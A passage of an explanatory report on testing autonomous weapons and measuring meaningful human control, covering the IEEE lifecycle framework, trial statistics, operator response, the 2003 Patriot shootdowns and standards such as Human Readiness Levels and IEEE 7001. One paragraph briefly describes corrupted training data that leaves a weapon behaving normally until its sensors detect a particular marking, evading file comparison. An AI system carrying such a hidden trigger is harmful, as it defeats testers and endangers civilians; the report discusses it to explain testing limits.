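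Shanahan lists the same nine stages in the same order and almost the same words, without mentioning the IEEE. He is a named participant in the AutoPractices project, whose survey also listed the stages without naming their source, so he may have encountered them there. Unlike Conn and Bode, he recommends the lifecycle approach to the Pentagon mainly to gain an advantage over China and Russia, and he wants faster development of autonomous systems, including lethal ones. The stages can serve this aim too, because a list of decisions does not determine how people should make them.

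This uptake comes from a small group of connected people. Assaad and Hepworth also took part in the AutoPractices project, and Conn is a member of its team. Hepworth runs the Australian Army's office for robotic and autonomous systems, which links the framework to a potential military user, but his paper with Assaad proposes a model and does not report army policy. The worked examples in these publications are hypothetical. They show that specialists find the stages useful for organising their thinking, but not whether the framework would change the design of a real weapon.

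### Two meanings of "lifecycle"

Some people associated with the framework have since criticised how people use the term "lifecycle". In June 2026, shortly before UN consultations in Geneva, Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues argued in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* that engineers and lawyers often mean different things by it. For engineers, a lifecycle is a largely linear sequence of phases that brings a system into operation. Lawyers, ethicists and political scientists often mean a continuing interaction between technology, institutions, rules and people. An engineer might therefore consider testing complete once the munition has passed, while a lawyer might see the move to farmland as a reason to test it again.

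Dorsey and colleagues treat the IEEE's work as an example of the engineering view. This description fits Assaad and Hepworth's four stages better than it fits the 2024 framework, which includes political considerations and allows stages to overlap. A shared vocabulary could reduce such misunderstandings. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an INSS article from the US National Defense University, recommends a common lexicon for the American military, its allies and the defence industry. But even with an agreed definition, engineers and lawyers might disagree about when a change in use requires a new review.

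Dorsey and colleagues also worry that lists of stages will become checklists. An organisation could tick off all nine stages and appear responsible without preventing any harmful use. In the tractor case, every stage took place, including a test with an impressive result. By their own account, one of the four critics helped develop the framework and two others have written about it. Bode co-chaired the IEEE group, and Assaad co-wrote two of the papers that build on its work.

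The 2024 framework proposes documentation from the planning phase onwards. Organisations would record a system's intended uses, the assumptions behind them, the test methods, the known limits of performance and the reviews people carried out. After deployment, they would add what they learned from using the system. For the munition, such a record could have connected the desert images to the decision about farmland. Reviewers would also have seen who accepted the rule about lost commands, and why.

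Records help only if someone reads them and can act on them. The engineers in the example documented the desert images in an annex, but the procurement officials never requested it. The AutoPractices Project acknowledges that documentation does not reduce risks by itself and depends on a culture in which people report problems honestly. Conn and colleagues expect the databases for individual weapons to remain largely confidential, so the farmer's family would probably have to rely on the military's own account of what went wrong.

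## Why human control is hard to write as design and test criteria

Standards for verifying autonomous weapons were lacking, so in 2016 the IEEE committee on weapons recommended a comprehensive set of protocols for verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does what its users need in real conditions). The only further reading it listed on the subject was ISO 13849-1, a standard for machinery control systems that grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. A guard on a factory press can be graded this way because the press stays in one place and nobody is trying to deceive it.

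A 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine called for manufacturers and militaries to certify their weapons to "as-yet-determined international standards". In 2022 Ariel Conn wrote in IEEE Spectrum that standardised testing "simply doesn't exist". No public standard appears to have filled the gap since. A symposium held by NATO's Science and Technology Organization concluded that researchers still had to develop robust metrics for meaningful human control.

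### The 2020 expert group's findings

Conn belonged to the expert group that IEEE SA convened in 2020. The group's report sorts ethical and technical challenges into ten categories but sets no pass criteria for any of them. The categories are common language, human control, legal obligations, robustness, testing, risk assessment, operational constraints, data, procurement and non-military use.

The categories depend on each other, so it is hard to write a test for just one. Testers cannot judge whether operators have effective control until engineers and lawyers agree on what "effective control" means. Testers also cannot judge robustness without knowing what data the software learned from, and the purchase contract may not entitle them to see that data.

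### Why test results may not hold in combat

Manufacturers usually test a component against its own specification. Suppose one company's camera delivers images half a second late, within its specification, and another company's tracking program treats every image as current. Both pass their tests, but together they place a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second ten metres behind its real position. Ten components have 45 possible pairs to test and twenty have 190, and testing pairs would still miss some faults that appear only when three components are combined. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, warn that people may control each system individually and still lose control of the combination.

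Retraining recognition software to spot a new tank changes numbers that the software also uses to recognise buses and ambulances, so the update can make it misidentify those vehicles. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, it may soon differ from the version that passed testing. Simulations may miss some circumstances even for a weapon that does not learn, and the IEEE committee thought that learning made this problem worse. It wanted a well-informed human in the loop to compensate, but this helps only with errors that the operator can see on the screen.

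Opponents will look for the cases that testers missed. A weapon might mistake a heated metal sheet for a tank in only one test out of 10,000 because such sheets are rare. An enemy who discovers the weakness can put out hundreds of them and make the error common. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) study for the US Navy, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) ask whether testers have attacked the system with inputs designed to deceive it. Such tests are worthwhile, but they mostly find weaknesses to attacks that someone has already thought of.

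An abort button that works in 99% of peacetime trials could work far less often in battle because of jamming. Testers can check that a weapon follows its preset rule for lost contact, such as crashing on open ground, but not that the ground will be empty.

Tampering can make a weapon behave differently in use than it did in testing. If someone alters the software after the test, comparing the digital fingerprints of the tested and fielded files can reveal the change. If an attacker corrupted the training data before the test, the two sets of files are identical and the comparison cannot detect the problem. The weapon could behave normally until its sensors detect a particular marking, and testers who do not know the marking are unlikely to try it.

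Legal judgements create a different difficulty for testers. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. An attack on a bridge that would probably kill two civilians might be lawful when an armoured column is about to cross, and unlawful the next day, when the column has gone. The bridge looks the same to the weapon's camera on both days. Testers can score whether software recognises a bridge, but to score its proportionality judgements they would need correct answers to compare against, and experienced lawyers may disagree on those.

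### The number of trials

Even a clearly defined failure takes many trials to rule out. As an illustration, suppose testers want 95% confidence that a weapon fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. The testers need this chance to be no more than 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

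They therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure, which takes about 300 days at ten trials a day. A plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4,740 trials. Even a weapon that fails only once in 2,000 uses, half the permitted rate, has about a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure.

The calculation holds only if the trials represent real use. If testers divide them equally among ten environments, each environment gets about 300. No failures in 300 trials supports a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100, so the failure rate in one environment, such as snow, could be ten times the overall figure. Repeating nearly identical attacks adds little evidence, because the trials are not independent. Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical, but any error in the simulator affects all of them. After an update, engineers have to start the count again unless they can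 show that some old results still apply.

### Testing the person's control

A machine may be reliable or unreliable regardless of how much human control it is under. Suppose one weapon proposes a wrong target in 2% of cases and its operator catches half of these errors, while another is wrong in 1% of cases and its operator approves everything. If neither operator rejects a correct proposal, both weapons attack the wrong target in 1% of cases. They would get the same score on a test of the combined result, although only the first operator prevents any wrong attacks.

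Testers therefore have to measure the person's contribution separately. They can start with the time the operator has to respond. If a weapon hits its target 12 seconds after alerting the operator, and an abort command takes 3 seconds to work, the operator has 9 seconds. If one operator in ten needs 11 seconds, those operators will be too late, even if the average response takes only 7 seconds. Testers can also measure how often operators abort successfully, including when the link is poor.

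How often operators catch wrong recommendations is harder to measure. If the machine is right 98% of the time, an operator who approves everything is also right 98% of the time, so testers can measure detection only on the wrong recommendations. To show with 95% confidence that operators catch more than 95% of them, testers need 59 wrong recommendations and no misses. At a realistic error rate of 2%, collecting 59 takes about 2,950 recommendations. Testers could save time by making half the recommendations wrong, but operators would soon learn to distrust the machine and would probably be more alert than in service. One operator's results are also a poor predictor of another's.

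An operator could pass all these tests without having meaningful human control. They might respond quickly, catch every planted error and abort reliably, yet see only a close-up of the target and know nothing about the people nearby. Planted errors also have known answers, which real decisions about civilian harm often lack. An operator who aborts freely in an exercise may hesitate in a unit where commanders punish missed targets. Boardman and McNeish describe the concern in UN talks over "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame, without enough time, understanding or influence.

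### Patriot crews in 2003

An incident in the 2003 Iraq war gives some support to the IEEE committee's point that people can hardly supervise automated air defences once they are on. On 23 March, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had no wider picture of the airspace, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working.

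The crew could have withheld fire, so a person formally had control. But the board found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training did not focus on recognising false alarms. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operation had been largely automatic. It accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but recommended more operator involvement.

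Two accidents are too few to estimate an error rate, and Patriot batteries also intercepted Iraqi missiles in that war, where trusting the system quickly was an advantage. Still, the Tornado case shows that crews might easily pass a test based on incoming missiles and yet fire at a friendly aircraft that the system has labelled a missile.

### Attempts at measurable criteria

Several organisations have tried to turn concerns about people and autonomy into something that engineers can check.

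| Attempt | What it measures | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Human Readiness Levels | Progress towards use by the intended operators, on nine levels | Whether the operators' role gives them enough control |
| 13 dimensions and 565 risk elements (Stumborg and colleagues) | Specific capabilities and safeguards, mostly by yes-or-no questions | Which questions matter for a mission, and what error rates are acceptable |
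| NATO research group's draft requirements | Six aspects of control, including time and understanding | How much of each is sufficient |
| US developmental and operational testing | Whether a system meets its requirements and works for troops in realistic conditions | What level of human judgement is "appropriate" |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency to different groups of people, on levels from 0 to 5 | Which level a system needs |

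The Human Readiness Level scale is a US national standard, ANSI/HFES 400-2021. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research, levels 4 to 6 cover demonstrations, and levels 7 to 9 cover full-scale testing, production and deployment, according to *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*. To move up a level, a project has to answer set questions and supply evidence that it meets exit criteria. The US Defense Department announced on 1 August 2025 that it had adopted the scale, according to DSIAC's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). Aerospace America reported in 2026 that Judi See, who led the committee that wrote the standard, expects it to appear in contracts with industry.

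Handley points out in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* that the standard gives no process for producing the evidence for a readiness level. It relies on each organisation's existing policies, and many organisations have no formal process. Two weapons could therefore reach the same level on evidence of very different quality. For autonomous weapons, the levels have a more basic limit. If the design requires a soldier only to launch the weapon, a level of 9 shows that soldiers can launch it well, but not that anyone controls what it attacks.

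Stumborg and colleagues began with 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, some of them by campaigners against autonomous weapons. They removed duplicates and sorted the remaining 565, worded as questions, into 13 dimensions, such as command and control, human-machine teaming and test adequacy. The dimensions are not testable by themselves, but engineers can turn each question into a requirement containing the word "shall". One question is whether an operator who has to take over from a failed system will understand the situation in time. Another is whether the false positive rate is below "a previously defined and acceptable value", which somebody still has to choose.

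The CNA team also removed concerns that could not be measured, tested or otherwise acted on. This makes the list more useful to engineers, but a weapon could satisfy every item and still raise the concerns the team removed. Some of the remaining questions also require legal judgements. For example, the team asks whether a system can avoid unlawfully harming facilities that serve both civilian and military purposes. For a power station that supplies a hospital and a radar, the answer depends on the particular attack, so a single "yes" before deployment would mean little.

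NATO's research comes closer to measuring control itself. An exploratory team identified six dimensions: freedom of choice, ability to influence the system, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behaviour. A later NATO group drafted requirements for each, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. The brackets mark values that each project must supply. Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as unambiguous and testable or measurable, so by their definition these drafts become requirements only once a project has filled in the brackets.

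Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that a single criterion for all autonomous weapons would be too strict for some and too permissive for others. Defences against incoming rockets may need less human control than weapons that look for targets in a populated area. But if each project sets its own criterion, a team that is behind schedule has a reason to decide that four seconds is enough time for an operator to make a decision. An outside reviewer would need to check both how the team chose that figure and whether the weapon met it.

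US testing, as Stumborg and colleagues summarise it, has two main steps. Developmental tests check that a system works. Operational tests repeat the checks in near-combat conditions and assess whether troops can use the system safely and depend on it. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing for autonomous weapons, in addition to its senior-level reviews. These procedures can expose a confusing screen or an abort command that arrives too late, provided someone has written a requirement covering the problem. They do not set a number for "appropriate" human judgement. According to the CNA study, no weapon that needed the senior review had been put forward by December 2021, so there were no past reviews to show how reviewers would interpret "appropriate".

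IEEE 7001, the transparency standard that began alongside *Ethically Aligned Design*, shows how an ethical principle can become testable. It defines separate levels of transparency for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. For users, level 1 requires the kind of information found in a manual, and level 2 adds interactive training material. Level 3 requires that users can ask the system why it just did something, and level 4 that they can ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanations adapted to the user's needs. An assessor can check whether each function exists without first deciding what transparency means in general.

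The standard leaves others to decide which level a given system should reach. It was also easier to write than a standard for human control would be, because many of its levels describe things a maker can provide, such as training material or a function that answers questions. Human control also depends on the operator, the enemy and the time available. A weapon could meet level 5 by clearly explaining every attack to an operator who cannot stop it.
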